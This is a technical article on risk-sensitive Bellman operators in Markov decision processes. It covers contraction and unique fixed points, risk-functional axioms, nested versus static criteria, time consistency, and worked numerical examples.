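# Risk-sensitive Bellman operators and the conditions for a unique fixed point

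## What is a Bellman operator, and why does a unique fixed point matter?

A Bellman operator is a map on functions used to calculate the long-run cost of a sequence of decisions. It takes an estimate of the long-run cost of each situation and returns a revised estimate, which is today's cost plus the discounted average of the long-run costs estimated for tomorrow's possible situations. Under suitable conditions, the true long-run cost is the operator's only fixed point, meaning the one function it returns unchanged. The operator is named after Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s developed dynamic programming, the method of solving a long decision problem one step at a time. A risk-sensitive Bellman operator replaces the average with another way of evaluating a random cost, usually one that gives bad outcomes more weight. The resulting operator may have no fixed point or several.

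### States, actions and costs

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each period, an agent observes a state s, picks an action a, incurs a cost c(s, a), and moves to a random next state s′ whose distribution depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for picking actions. It may use the whole history, but the simplest kind always picks the same action π(s) in state s.

Since the process never ends, the sum of all costs may be infinite. A discount factor β, at least 0 and below 1, deals with this by multiplying a cost n periods ahead by βⁿ. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, used the same device for daily income and called the undiscounted case, β = 1, "substantially more difficult". The value function of a policy π gives the expected discounted total from each starting state:

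V_π(s) = E[ c(s₀, π(s₀)) + β c(s₁, π(s₁)) + β² c(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ], with s₀ = s.

If every cost is at most C in absolute value, this total is at most C/(1 − β). The optimal value function V* gives the lowest expected total that any policy can achieve from each state.

Comparing policies one by one is rarely practical. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and each additional state triples that number. The Bellman operator lets us solve an equation instead of searching through them.

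### The operator for one policy and for the best policy

For a fixed policy π, the risk-neutral Bellman operator turns a function v into the function

(T_π v)(s) = c(s, π(s)) + β E[v(s′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. For the best policy, the operator also minimises over actions:

(T v)(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + β E[v(s′)] }.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) interprets the first formula as the expected cost when the agent plays for one period, then stops and incurs a final cost of v(s′). Applying T_π to the zero function n times therefore gives the expected cost of the first n periods. The full value function V_π also splits into the first period's cost and the cost of all later periods, so it satisfies the Bellman equation V_π = T_π V_π, which means it is a fixed point of T_π.

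When the number of states is finite, the equation for one policy is a linear system, and inverting a matrix solves it. The equation V = T V is not linear, because of the minimum. The usual way to solve it is value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies T repeatedly. How T changes the distance between functions determines whether value iteration converges and whether the answer depends on the starting guess.

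### Contraction, Banach's theorem and Blackwell's conditions

The supremum norm measures the size of a function by its largest absolute value over all states, written ‖v‖. The distance between two guesses v and w is then ‖v − w‖, the largest disagreement between them in any state. An operator is a contraction if there is a number κ below 1 such that

‖T v − T w‖ ≤ κ ‖v − w‖ for all v and w.

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction from a complete space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. A space is complete if it contains the limit of every sequence whose terms become arbitrarily close to one another. The bounded functions form a complete space under the supremum norm. According to *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual way to prove that a unique optimal value function exists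 is to show that the Bellman operator is a contraction and then cite Banach's theorem.

T can't have two different fixed points v and w, because applying T would leave the distance between them unchanged, whereas a contraction must shrink it. To see why a fixed point exists, consider the guesses produced by applying T repeatedly. Each iteration changes the guess by at most κ times as much as the previous one. Since κ < 1, the changes have a finite sum, and because the space is complete, the guesses converge to a limit.

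In 1965 David Blackwell gave two conditions that together make an operator on bounded functions a contraction, and that are often easier to check than the definition itself:

- Monotonicity: if v ≤ w in every state, then T v ≤ T w in every state.
- Discounting: for some β below 1, adding a constant k ≥ 0 to v raises T v by at most βk, so that T(v + k) ≤ T v + βk.

To prove this, let d = ‖v − w‖. Then v ≤ w + d everywhere, so monotonicity followed by discounting gives T v ≤ T(w + d) ≤ T w + βd. Swapping v and w gives T w ≤ T v + βd, so ‖T v − T w‖ ≤ βd.

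The risk-neutral operators pass both tests. Probabilities are never negative, so a higher guess cannot produce a lower expectation. Probabilities sum to one, so adding a constant k to the guess adds k to the expectation, and βk after discounting. Taking a minimum over actions preserves both properties. The argument does not require the expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the expectations, so it also works for some nonlinear replacements for the expectation.

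It remains to show that the unique fixed point of T is the lowest achievable cost, which uniqueness alone does not guarantee. Suppose V solves V = T V. Under any policy, including one that uses the whole history, the expected cost of one period plus β times the expected value of V at the next state is at least V(s), because V(s) is the minimum of this sum over actions. Repeating this over n periods shows that the expected discounted cost of those periods, plus βⁿ times the expected value of V at the state then reached, is at least V(s). If V is bounded, the βⁿ term vanishes as n grows, so no policy can do better than V. A policy that picks a minimising action in every state attains V. Grand-Clément proves this for finite MDPs, and *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a class of bounded functions that the operator maps into itself.

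### A two-state chain

Consider a chain with two states and no choices, so that T_π and T coincide. State 2 costs 1 per period and is absorbing: once there, the process stays there. State 1 costs nothing, and from it the process moves to either state with probability one half. The discount factor is 0.9. The Bellman equation consists of two lines:

V(2) = 1 + 0.9 V(2)

V(1) = 0 + 0.9 (½ V(1) + ½ V(2))

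The first line gives V(2) = 10. Substituting this into the second gives 0.55 V(1) = 4.5, so V(1) is about 8.18. Starting in the free state saves less than 2 out of 10, because the process leaves it after two periods on average.

Value iteration from a guess of zero approaches the same numbers:

| Round | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.90 | 8.10 |
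| 3 | 1.06 | 2.71 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 3.44 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 4.70 | 6.51 | 3.49 |
| 50 | 8.13 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 8.18 | 10 | 0 |

The largest error is multiplied by exactly 0.9 each round, the slowest rate of convergence that the contraction property allows. The values also converge to the same limit from a guess that is too high. Starting from 20 in both states, they fall to 18 and 19 after one round and to 16.65 and 18.1 after two.

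We can't compute the error of a guess without knowing the fixed point, but we can bound it if the operator is a contraction. In Grand-Clément's version of the bound, a guess is within ε of the fixed point if one more round would change it by at most ε(1 − β). For an accuracy of 0.01 in the chain, where β = 0.9, the change must fall to 0.001, which takes 66 rounds. Raising β to 0.99 increases this to 917 rounds, and at β = 1 the guarantee disappears. When there are actions to choose, a policy that is optimal against a guess within ε of V* is worse than the best policy by at most 2εβ/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the values can therefore reduce performance by up to 0.18.

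### What is lost without uniqueness

Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, shows how quickly things go wrong with an undiscounted problem that has a single state. The agent can leave for good at a cost b, or stay for another period at a cost a. The operator acts on a single number J:

T J = min{ b, a + J }.

If staying has a positive cost, the only fixed point is b, and leaving at once is optimal. If staying is free and leaving costs 5, the lowest cost is 0, since the agent can stay forever. But the operator is then T J = min{5, J}, and every number up to 5 is a fixed point. The true value solves the equation, but so do −3 and 4.2, so solving the equation does not identify the lowest cost. Value iteration from a guess of 8 moves to 5 and stops there, while from a guess of 4.2 it does not move. If instead the agent earns 1 for each period spent in the state (a = −1), there is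 no finite fixed point, and the iterates fall without limit.

Iteration can converge to the wrong fixed point from almost any starting guess. Bertsekas also considers a system whose position x grows by a fixed factor in each period unless a control u counteracts the growth, at a cost of u². Take the factor to be 2, so that the next position is 2x + u. Setting u = 0 in every period costs nothing, so the optimal cost is 0 everywhere. One round of iteration turns a guess of the form px² into 4p/(1 + p) times x², which leaves two fixed points of this form, p = 0 and p = 3. Starting from p = 1, the iterates are 2, 2.67, 2.91 and so on, converging to 3, as they do from every other positive start. The limit, 3x², is the lowest cost among linear policies that bring the system to rest. That is the answer to a different problem, and a user could not tell this from the iteration alone.

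The same problem affects reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates values from experience. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) studies tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit this place again and again". When the discount factor in its reward scheme equals 1, the Bellman equation has multiple solutions, and the wrong ones can lead the agent to choose worse actions. The paper restores uniqueness by setting the value to zero in every group of states that the process can never leave and that contains no success.

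Discounting alone does not guarantee a unique fixed point when there are infinitely many states. For example, if a process always moves from state n to state n + 1 with zero reward, and β = 0.9, the Bellman equation is v(n) = 0.9 v(n + 1). The true value, zero, solves it, but so does v(n) = k(10/9)ⁿ for every number k. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2020) makes the general point that an infinite state space can allow a continuum of finite solutions even with a discount factor below 1. This is consistent with Banach's theorem, because the operator is a contraction on bounded functions and zero is the only bounded solution. The other solutions are unbounded, so the theorem does not cover them. A claim of uniqueness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of functions to which it applies.

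These examples suggest asking separately whether the operator is well defined, so that T v is again a finite function of the same kind as v, whether it has a fixed point, and whether that fixed point is the only one in a named class. Even the plain expectation is not well defined in this sense if the next state is n with probability proportional to 1/n² and the guess is v(n) = n, because the expected guess is then infinite. The problem with a = −1 has a well-defined operator but no finite fixed point, while the drifting process has many fixed points. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, call a unique fixed point for each policy's operator "a minimal precondition for a coherent dynamic program", because without one, policies have no well-defined lifetime costs to compare. Contraction is popular because it establishes existence and uniqueness together,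 but it is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

### Replacing the expectation

A risk functional is a rule that turns a random cost into one number. Examples include the expectation, the worst possible outcome, and the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The expectation assigns the same number to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million as to a sure loss of a thousand. Anyone who would be ruined by losing a million has good reason to want a rule that assigns the two different numbers.

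Grand-Clément works with rewards and notes that costs would work equally well, because E[X] = −E[−X]. Most risk functionals lack this symmetry. For example, if a cost is either 0 or 10, the worst case is the maximum, 10. Negating the cost, taking the maximum and negating the result gives 0, the best case. A formula for rewards therefore needs to be converted before it applies to costs.

Uniqueness also matters more when the value function is defined as a fixed point. In the risk-neutral case, the value function is defined separately as the expected total cost, and the fixed point is a way to compute it. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead applies an entropic certainty equivalent, which is built from the average of exponentials, to the continuation value at every step, and defines a policy's value as the bounded solution of the resulting equation. If that equation had a second bounded solution,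 the policy's value would be undefined.

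## How is the operator defined when a risk functional replaces the expectation?

Let ρ be the risk functional that replaces the expectation in the Bellman operator. How much of the risk-neutral theory still holds depends on which properties ρ shares with the expectation and on whether the discount factor multiplies ρ's output or its input, a choice that makes no difference for the expectation.

### Axioms for a risk functional

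Let X and Y be random costs. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, work with the following properties, among others:

- Monotone: if X ≤ Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariant: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for every sure amount m.
- Positively homogeneous: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditive: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).
- Convex: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.
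- Fatou property: if costs X₁, X₂, … converge to X, and one random variable with enough finite moments bounds them all in absolute value, then ρ(X) is at most the lower limit of the numbers ρ(Xₙ).

Bäuerle and Glauner describe monotonicity and translation invariance as the minimum the literature expects of any risk functional. A functional with both is monetary, and one that is also positively homogeneous and subadditive is coherent. Convexity means that the risk of a weighted average of two positions is at most the same weighted average of their risks. For positively homogeneous functionals, convexity is equivalent to subadditivity. When there are infinitely many actions, the Fatou property, compact action sets and suitable continuity of the model together ensure that some action attains the minimum in the Bellman operator.

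Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the cost, the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least α. Expected shortfall (ES) at level α is the average of the quantiles from α to 1.

| Property | Expectation | Entropic risk (θ > 0) | ES | VaR | Mean plus k standard deviations (k > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Translation invariant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
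| Positively homogeneous | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Subadditive | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Convex | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fatou property | yes | yes, if exponential moments are finite | yes | yes | yes |

Small examples explain the entries marked "no". A cost that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has entropic risk log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.62 at θ = 1. Doubling the cost raises the risk to log((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43, which is more than twice as much, so entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. It is not subadditive either, because the doubled cost is the original cost added to itself.

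VaR is not subadditive. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 4 per cent. At level 0.95, each loan has a VaR of 0, but the pair has a VaR of 100 because the chance that at least one fails is 7.84 per cent. VaR and ES are both distortion risk measures, which evaluate a non-negative cost X as the integral of g(P(X > x)) over x, for some increasing function g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Such a measure is subadditive exactly when g is concave. For ES, g(u) is the smaller of u/(1 − α) and 1, which is concave, while for VaR, g jumps from 0 to 1 at 1 − α and so is not concave.

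The mean plus k times the standard deviation fails the more basic test of monotonicity. With k = 1, a sure cost of 1 evaluates to 1, but a cost that is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise evaluates to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, even though it is never higher. An agent minimising this value would choose the sure cost. The same reversal occurs for every k > 0 if the chance of a zero cost is small enough. In a Bellman operator, raising the estimate of tomorrow's value can therefore lower today's value. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) includes a related functional that penalises only deviations above the mean and is coherent if the multiplier lies between 0 and 1.

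### The one-step functional and the operator

In state s, under action a, a guess v turns the random next state s′ into a random number v(s′). Write ρ(v | s, a) for the risk functional applied to v(s′) when s′ has the distribution that s and a determine. This is the one-step conditional functional. Putting it in place of the conditional expectation gives the operator for a fixed policy π,

(T_π v)(s) = c(s, π(s)) + β ρ(v | s, π(s)),

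and the operator for the best policy,

(T v)(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + β ρ(v | s, a) }.

Shen and colleagues use this form and let the functional ρ vary with the current state and action, so that an agent can be cautious in some states and risk-seeking in others. They exclude dependence on the whole history because it would make an infinite-horizon problem computationally infeasible. Fan and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Process-Based Risk Measures for Observable and Partially Observable Discrete-Time Controlled Systems*, also give a theoretical reason for the restriction. They start from general risk measures on whole processes and show that those satisfying a form of consistency over time reduce to a collection of law-invariant functionals acting on functions of the state. A law-invariant functional gives the same value to any two costs with the same distribution.

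Bäuerle and Glauner place the cost and the discount factor inside the functional:

(T v)(s) = min over a of ρ( c(s, a, s′) + β v(s′) ).

This form covers costs that depend on where the process goes next, such as damage from an accident during the transition. The finite-horizon proof allows policies that use the whole history and shows that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the date. It requires compact action sets, continuity conditions, suitable bounds on the costs and values, and a law-invariant monetary functional with the Fatou property, which need not be coherent.

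### Where the discount factor goes

If the agent knows the cost before the transition, translation invariance gives ρ(c + βv) = c + ρ(βv). Positive homogeneity then gives ρ(βv) = βρ(v), so the two operators agree. This holds for the expectation, ES and VaR, which have both properties. If the cost depends on the next state, applying ρ to the cost and the continuation value separately can change the result even for a coherent functional, because a high cost today may come with a low continuation value. Subadditivity gives only ρ(c + βv) ≤ ρ(c) + βρ(v).

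Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. Writing ρ_θ for entropic risk with parameter θ,

ρ_θ(βv) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θβv)] = β · (1/(βθ)) log E[exp(βθv)] = β ρ_βθ(v).

Discounting inside therefore has the same effect as discounting outside with the smaller risk parameter βθ. Suppose tomorrow's value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, β = 0.9 and θ = 0.1. The discounted expectation is 4.5. Discounting outside gives 5.58, and discounting inside gives 5.48. The inside version is never larger, because entropic risk rises with θ. A value of θ estimated under one convention should be converted before it is used under the other.

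Both operators apply the same rule in every period. A different approach is to convert every cost to period-0 money before nesting, which gives

c₀ + ρ( βc₁ + ρ( β²c₂ + … ) ).

Shen and colleagues call this the natural extension of the discounted problem, but they prefer c + βρ(v). The two expressions are equal when the functional is positively homogeneous. For entropic risk, they cite Chung and Sobel's 1987 proof that minimising the expression in period-0 money may require a policy that changes over time, so no operator on functions of the state alone can describe the optimum.

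### What the fixed point measures

Applying T_π repeatedly to the zero function produces c₀ + βρ(c₁ + βρ(c₂ + …)). If these expressions converge, the limit is a fixed point of T_π and gives the nested criterion for the policy. Its value at s is the sure cost today that the agent considers equivalent to all costs from s onward, provided the agent works backwards and replaces each uncertain future with a sure amount before evaluating the preceding step. The nested criterion generally differs from the static criterion, which applies ρ once to the total discounted cost.

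Nested and static ES differ for two fair coin flips that each cost 0 or 1, with no discounting. ES at level 0.5 is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Before the second flip, the worst half is the outcome 1, so the remaining cost evaluates to 1 whatever happened on the first flip. Before the first flip, the agent therefore faces 0 + 1 or 1 + 1, and the worst half is 2, so the nested ES is 2. The static ES is computed from the total cost. The four equally likely totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the worst two average 1.5, so the static ES is 1.5.

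Entropic risk with θ = 1 gives the same value for the nested and static evaluations. The second flip has risk log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.62. The nested evaluation adds this constant to each outcome of the first flip, so by translation invariance the total is 2 log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 1.24. The static value is log E[exp(X₁ + X₂)]. Since the flips are independent, the expectation factors into E[exp(X₁)] E[exp(X₂)], which also gives 2 log((1 + e)/2).

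The gap between nested and static ES widens as the number of flips grows:

| Flips | Expected total | Static ES | Nested ES | Entropic risk, nested or static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.23 | 10 | 6.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 53.98 | 100 | 62.01 |

Nested ES always equals the highest possible total, which for 100 flips has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. With static ES, good and bad luck largely cancel, so the evaluation per flip approaches the mean. Entropic risk lies between the two at 100 flips. Even in the static version, entropic risk exceeds the mean by an amount proportional to the number of flips, so nesting is not the only source of caution in long problems.

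Nesting can also make an evaluation less cautious. The VaR of one flip at level 0.5 is 0, so nested VaR assigns 0 to any number of flips, although the static VaR of two flips is 1. Nested ES can also be lower than static ES. Suppose the cost is 5 after heads, while after tails it is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. At level 0.5, the ES of the tails branch is 2, and the worst half of {5, 2} is 5, so the nested ES is 5. The worst half of all outcomes combines the cost of 10 (probability 0.05) with the cost of 5 (probability 0.45), so the static ES is 5.5.

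### Time consistency and what is special about entropic risk

The main argument for nesting is that static criteria can contradict themselves over time. Consider two plans whose costs depend on a first coin flip and, in some cases, a second one:

| Plan | After heads | After tails | Static ES (0.5) today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 for sure | 1 or 0 | 4 |

An agent who minimises static expected shortfall (ES) chooses plan A today. ES is 5 for A and 4 for B after heads, and 2 for A and 1 for B after tails. The agent therefore knows today that it will prefer B tomorrow, whichever way the coin lands. Nested ES is 5 for A and 4 for B, so an agent who minimises it chooses B from the start.

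The general theory describes such choices with a dynamic risk measure. *Risk-Averse Optimal Path Problems for Markov Models* (Ruszczyński and Çavuş, 2011) defines this as a sequence of conditional risk measures, one for each period, each of which evaluates the remaining costs using the information available at that time. A dynamic risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever one cost is certain to be evaluated at least as high as another tomorrow, it is also evaluated at least as high today. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) proves that every time-consistent dynamic monetary risk measure is a composition of one-step risk measures. An agent who requires time consistency must therefore use a nested criterion, though some nested criteria also have a static formula.

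Nested ES gains consistency, but its value then depends on when information arrives. If the agent sees both coin flips at once, it evaluates the total in one step and gets 1.5. It gets 2 if it sees them one after the other, although the total has the same distribution.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, show that only entropic risk avoids this trade-off. Their theorem concerns dynamic risk measures with three properties:

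- Time consistency, as defined above.
- Law invariance, in the sense that the evaluation at time zero depends only on the distribution of the final outcome.
- Relevance, which means that a possible loss with no offsetting gain always receives a positive evaluation.

The only such measures are entropic, with the same θ in every period. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) gives a version of this result for a finite horizon of at least two periods, on a standard probability space where each period brings new continuous randomness. θ can be any real number or +∞. The measure is the expectation when θ = 0 and the worst case when θ = +∞, and a negative θ describes a risk-seeking agent.

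A companion result makes the theorem less mysterious. Kupper and Schachermayer also consider functionals that need not be translation invariant. Under law invariance, time consistency, strict monotonicity and some regularity conditions, these must have the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for a strictly increasing, continuous function u. Such a functional passes through nesting unchanged: the inner step produces u⁻¹ of a conditional expectation, the outer step applies u and cancels the inverse, and the two expectations merge into one. Translation invariance then leaves only linear and exponential u, which correspond to the expectation and entropic risk. (The same formula reappears in recursive utility, where it need not be translation invariant.)

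How restrictive the theorem is depends on whether one accepts its definition of law invariance. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* proposes a weaker requirement that accounts for how information arrives over time. Under this definition, any sequence of relevant, law-invariant one-step measures with the Fatou property produces an admissible time-consistent measure, including nested ES. An agent who accepts that the evaluation can depend on whether news arrives gradually has no reason to prefer entropic risk on these grounds.

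### The static entropic criterion with discounting

Nested and static entropic risk agreed in the coin-flip example because there was no discounting. With β < 1, the fixed point of c + βρ_θ(v) no longer equals the entropic risk of the total discounted cost. *Beyond Expectation* bounds the difference for a fixed policy and shows that the difference shrinks at least in proportion to |θ| as θ approaches 0. Minimising the static criterion exactly requires a recursion with θ as an additional state variable.

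Let W(s, θ) be the lowest entropic risk of the total discounted cost from state s. Write the total as c₀ + βR, where R is the total from tomorrow onwards, discounted to tomorrow. The first cost is known and comes out of the functional. For the rest, taking the expectation conditional on the next state gives

(1/θ) log E[exp(θβR)] = (1/θ) log E[ E[exp(βθR) | s′] ].

The inner expectation is the one that defines entropic risk with parameter βθ. From the next state onwards, the agent should therefore minimise entropic risk with this smaller parameter, which gives

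W(s, θ) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (1/θ) log E[exp(βθ W(s′, βθ))] }.

Under the static criterion, the risk parameter falls from θ to βθ, β²θ and so on. Discounting makes distant costs small in period-0 money, and exponential utility is nearly linear over small amounts, so the agent treats the distant future almost risk-neutrally. If the discount factor is instead placed inside the risk functional, the effective parameter is βθ in every period.

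As a result, the best action in a given state can depend on the date. *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) studies how long this lasts when there are finitely many states and actions. It proves that for each β there is an interval of risk parameters next to zero on which a single stationary policy is optimal. Because βⁿθ eventually enters this interval, every θ has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after finitely many steps. If the interval extends to θ̄ > 0 and θ > θ̄, this takes at most about log(θ/θ̄)/log(1/β) steps. An earlier paper stated the result, but Bäuerle and colleagues found an incorrect inequality in its proof and supplied a new argument.

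A repeated lottery, in which a win pays 7 (a cost of −7), illustrates how the best policy can change over time. Each lottery takes two periods. Before each one, the agent chooses one of three options: pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and accept a 20 per cent chance. With β = 0.95 and, in cost terms, θ = 1, the best policy takes the payment of 1 in the first four lotteries, then pays 1 for the 80 per cent chance in every later one. Its certainty equivalent is a gain of 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best policy that never changes.

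Under the nested criterion with the same θ, the agent instead takes the payment of 1 in every lottery, under either placement of the discount factor. The expected discounted gain is 23.9, compared with 37.4 for the static optimum and 44.3 for a risk-neutral agent, who always pays for the better odds. In this example, keeping θ fixed gives a stationary policy but loses nearly half of the risk-neutral agent's expected gain.

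Bäuerle and colleagues point out that with infinitely many states there may be no optimal policy that ever becomes stationary. Even in finite problems, the interval of parameters θ for which a stationary policy is optimal can change abruptly with the discount factor β. In one seven-state example, the interval extends to θ = 3.49 at β = ½, but its length tends to zero as β approaches ½ from either side.

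The shrinking parameter does not by itself make the static entropic criterion time-inconsistent. Measured in period-0 money, the parameter stays at θ, and the original plan remains optimal for an agent who keeps using that measure. Inconsistency can arise if the agent instead applies the full θ to current money in each new period, which is equivalent to a parameter of θ/βⁿ in period-0 money that rises over time. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that entropic risk is time-consistent when the parameter is constant. For a rising parameter, the survey establishes only acceptance consistency, which means that the agent accepts today anything that is sure to be acceptable tomorrow, but may also accept something that will be unacceptable tomorrow. In the lottery example, such an agent would plan to pay for better odds from the fifth lottery onwards, but would take the payment again on reaching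 it.

### Risk functionals as worst cases

Risk functionals also have a dual form, in which the agent takes an ordinary expectation but an imagined adversary chooses the probabilities. For a coherent functional that has the Fatou property and satisfies a mild finiteness condition, Bäuerle and Glauner state the representation

ρ(X) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X],

where 𝒬 is a set of probability distributions. For ES at level α, this set contains the distributions that multiply the original probability of any event by at most 1/(1 − α).

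At level 0.5, the adversary can therefore at most double a probability, which is enough to make a fair coin certain to cost 1. In the nested criterion, the adversary can do this at every flip, so two flips cost 2 in total. This multiplies the probability of two costly flips by four. The static adversary can at most double the probability of each complete sequence. It can raise the probability of two costly flips from a quarter to a half, but must put the rest on sequences that cost 1 or less, so the maximum expected total is 1.5. With n flips, the nested adversary can multiply the probability of a sequence by 2ⁿ, which is why nested ES was so high in the table of coin flips.

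In the entropic case, the adversary may choose any distribution but pays for departing from the original distribution P:

ρ_θ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) }.

Here KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected value under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero when Q equals P. The maximising distribution multiplies each original probability by a factor proportional to exp(θX), so costly outcomes become more likely. For one coin flip with θ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of a cost of 1 from 0.5 to 0.73. The expected cost is then 0.73, and subtracting the penalty of 0.11 leaves 0.62. *Beyond Expectation* uses the formula to turn the logarithm of an expectation into an optimisation problem for a learning algorithm. If the algorithm uses a distribution other than the maximising one, the resulting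 bound is below the true value by exactly the relative entropy between the two distributions.

The relative entropy of a whole path is the sum of the expected relative entropies of its steps. Without discounting, an adversary who pays step by step therefore faces the same total charge as one who pays once for the entire path, and nested and static entropic risk coincide. Discounting breaks this equality. A cost in period n has weight βⁿ under every criterion, but the weight on the penalty for distorting the transition from period n to n + 1 differs:

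| Criterion | Weight on the penalty |
|---|---|
| Nested, c + βρ_θ(v) | βⁿ⁺¹/θ |
| Nested, c + ρ_θ(βv) | βⁿ/θ |
| Static | 1/θ |

Under the static criterion, the adversary incurs the same penalty for distorting a distant transition as for distorting an early one, but the distant distortion affects smaller discounted costs. The distortion therefore fades with time. In the nested versions, the penalty shrinks at the same rate as the discounted costs, so distant transitions remain as distorted as early ones.

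For coherent functionals, the dual form also gives the infinite-horizon fixed point a meaning in terms of total cost. Bäuerle and Glauner show, under slightly stronger conditions on the costs and the probability space, that the nested value equals the lowest worst-case expected total discounted cost. The worst case is over all ways of choosing a distribution from 𝒬 at every step. The problem is then a distributionally robust MDP, a decision problem whose transition probabilities are uncertain within a known set.

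### Is the nested criterion the right one?

Besides providing time consistency, nesting lets the operator act on functions of the state alone. The fixed-point methods for the risk-neutral case may then work, and when they do, they normally give a stationary optimal policy. A static criterion usually requires a larger state, which must include the current value of θ for entropic risk and generally a record of the costs so far for static ES. The recursion for W shows that the larger state can be manageable, but the solution is then a function of the original state and another variable.

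The objection that nested values are hard to interpret is strongest for ES. A static ES at level 0.95 is the average total cost in the worst 5 per cent of runs, which a regulator or a board can understand. Nested ES has no such description. If an accident has a 5 per cent chance in each period, nested ES at this level evaluates the future as if the accident happened in every period, although the probability of ten accidents in ten independent periods is about 10⁻¹³. The nested value also depends on the length of a period, because splitting one period into two lets the adversary reweight the probabilities twice. A level chosen for annual decisions therefore has to be recalibrated for daily ones.

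The worst-case reading partly resolves this objection. If the agent doubts the transition probabilities, and the errors could differ from one step to the next, a fresh set of distributions at each step describes the problem well, and the size of the set can come from the data used to estimate the probabilities. This defence is much weaker for coin flips or lotteries with known odds, because there is no model error to guard against and the caution in a nested value reflects only the agent's attitude to risk, compounded at every step. In such problems, a user who cares about the tail of the total cost should check a policy from a nested operator against the static criterion, for example by simulating complete runs.

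## When do discounting and bounded costs guarantee one fixed point?

When costs are bounded and β is below 1, the risk-sensitive Bellman operator has exactly one bounded fixed point for every risk functional that is monotone and translation invariant. The proof does not use convexity, subadditivity or positive homogeneity, so the result covers value-at-risk (VaR) and entropic risk with either sign of θ, as well as coherent functionals such as expected shortfall (ES).

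### The contraction theorem

Suppose that every cost is at most C in absolute value, and that each one-step functional is monotone and translation invariant and assigns 0 to a sure cost of 0. Take any two bounded functions v and w, and let d = ‖v − w‖.

In every state v ≤ w + d. Monotonicity then gives ρ(v | s, a) ≤ ρ(w + d | s, a), and by translation invariance the right-hand side equals ρ(w | s, a) + d. Swapping v and w gives the reverse inequality, so

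|ρ(v | s, a) − ρ(w | s, a)| ≤ ‖v − w‖.

A functional with this property is non-expansive, meaning it never increases the distance between two functions. For a given action, the cost c(s, a) is the same for both functions and cancels, so the two values of c + βρ differ by at most βd.

The minimum over actions preserves this bound. For a state s and any small ε > 0, choose an action a whose value under w is within ε of the minimum. The same action is available under v, so

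(T v)(s) ≤ c(s, a) + β ρ(v | s, a) ≤ c(s, a) + β ρ(w | s, a) + βd ≤ (T w)(s) + ε + βd.

Since ε can be as small as we like, (T v)(s) ≤ (T w)(s) + βd. Swapping v and w again gives

‖T v − T w‖ ≤ β ‖v − w‖.

Banach's theorem requires T to map bounded functions to bounded functions. The values of v lie between −‖v‖ and ‖v‖, so by the same two properties ρ(v | s, a) does too, and T v is at most C + β‖v‖ in absolute value. With infinitely many states, T v must also be measurable, which usually follows from continuity conditions on the model. T therefore has exactly one bounded fixed point V, and ‖V‖ ≤ C/(1 − β), the same bound as in the risk-neutral case.

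The proof is shorter if the discount factor is inside the functional. The random costs c + βv and c + βw differ by at most βd, so ρ(c + βv) and ρ(c + βw) do too. This version also covers costs that depend on the next state.

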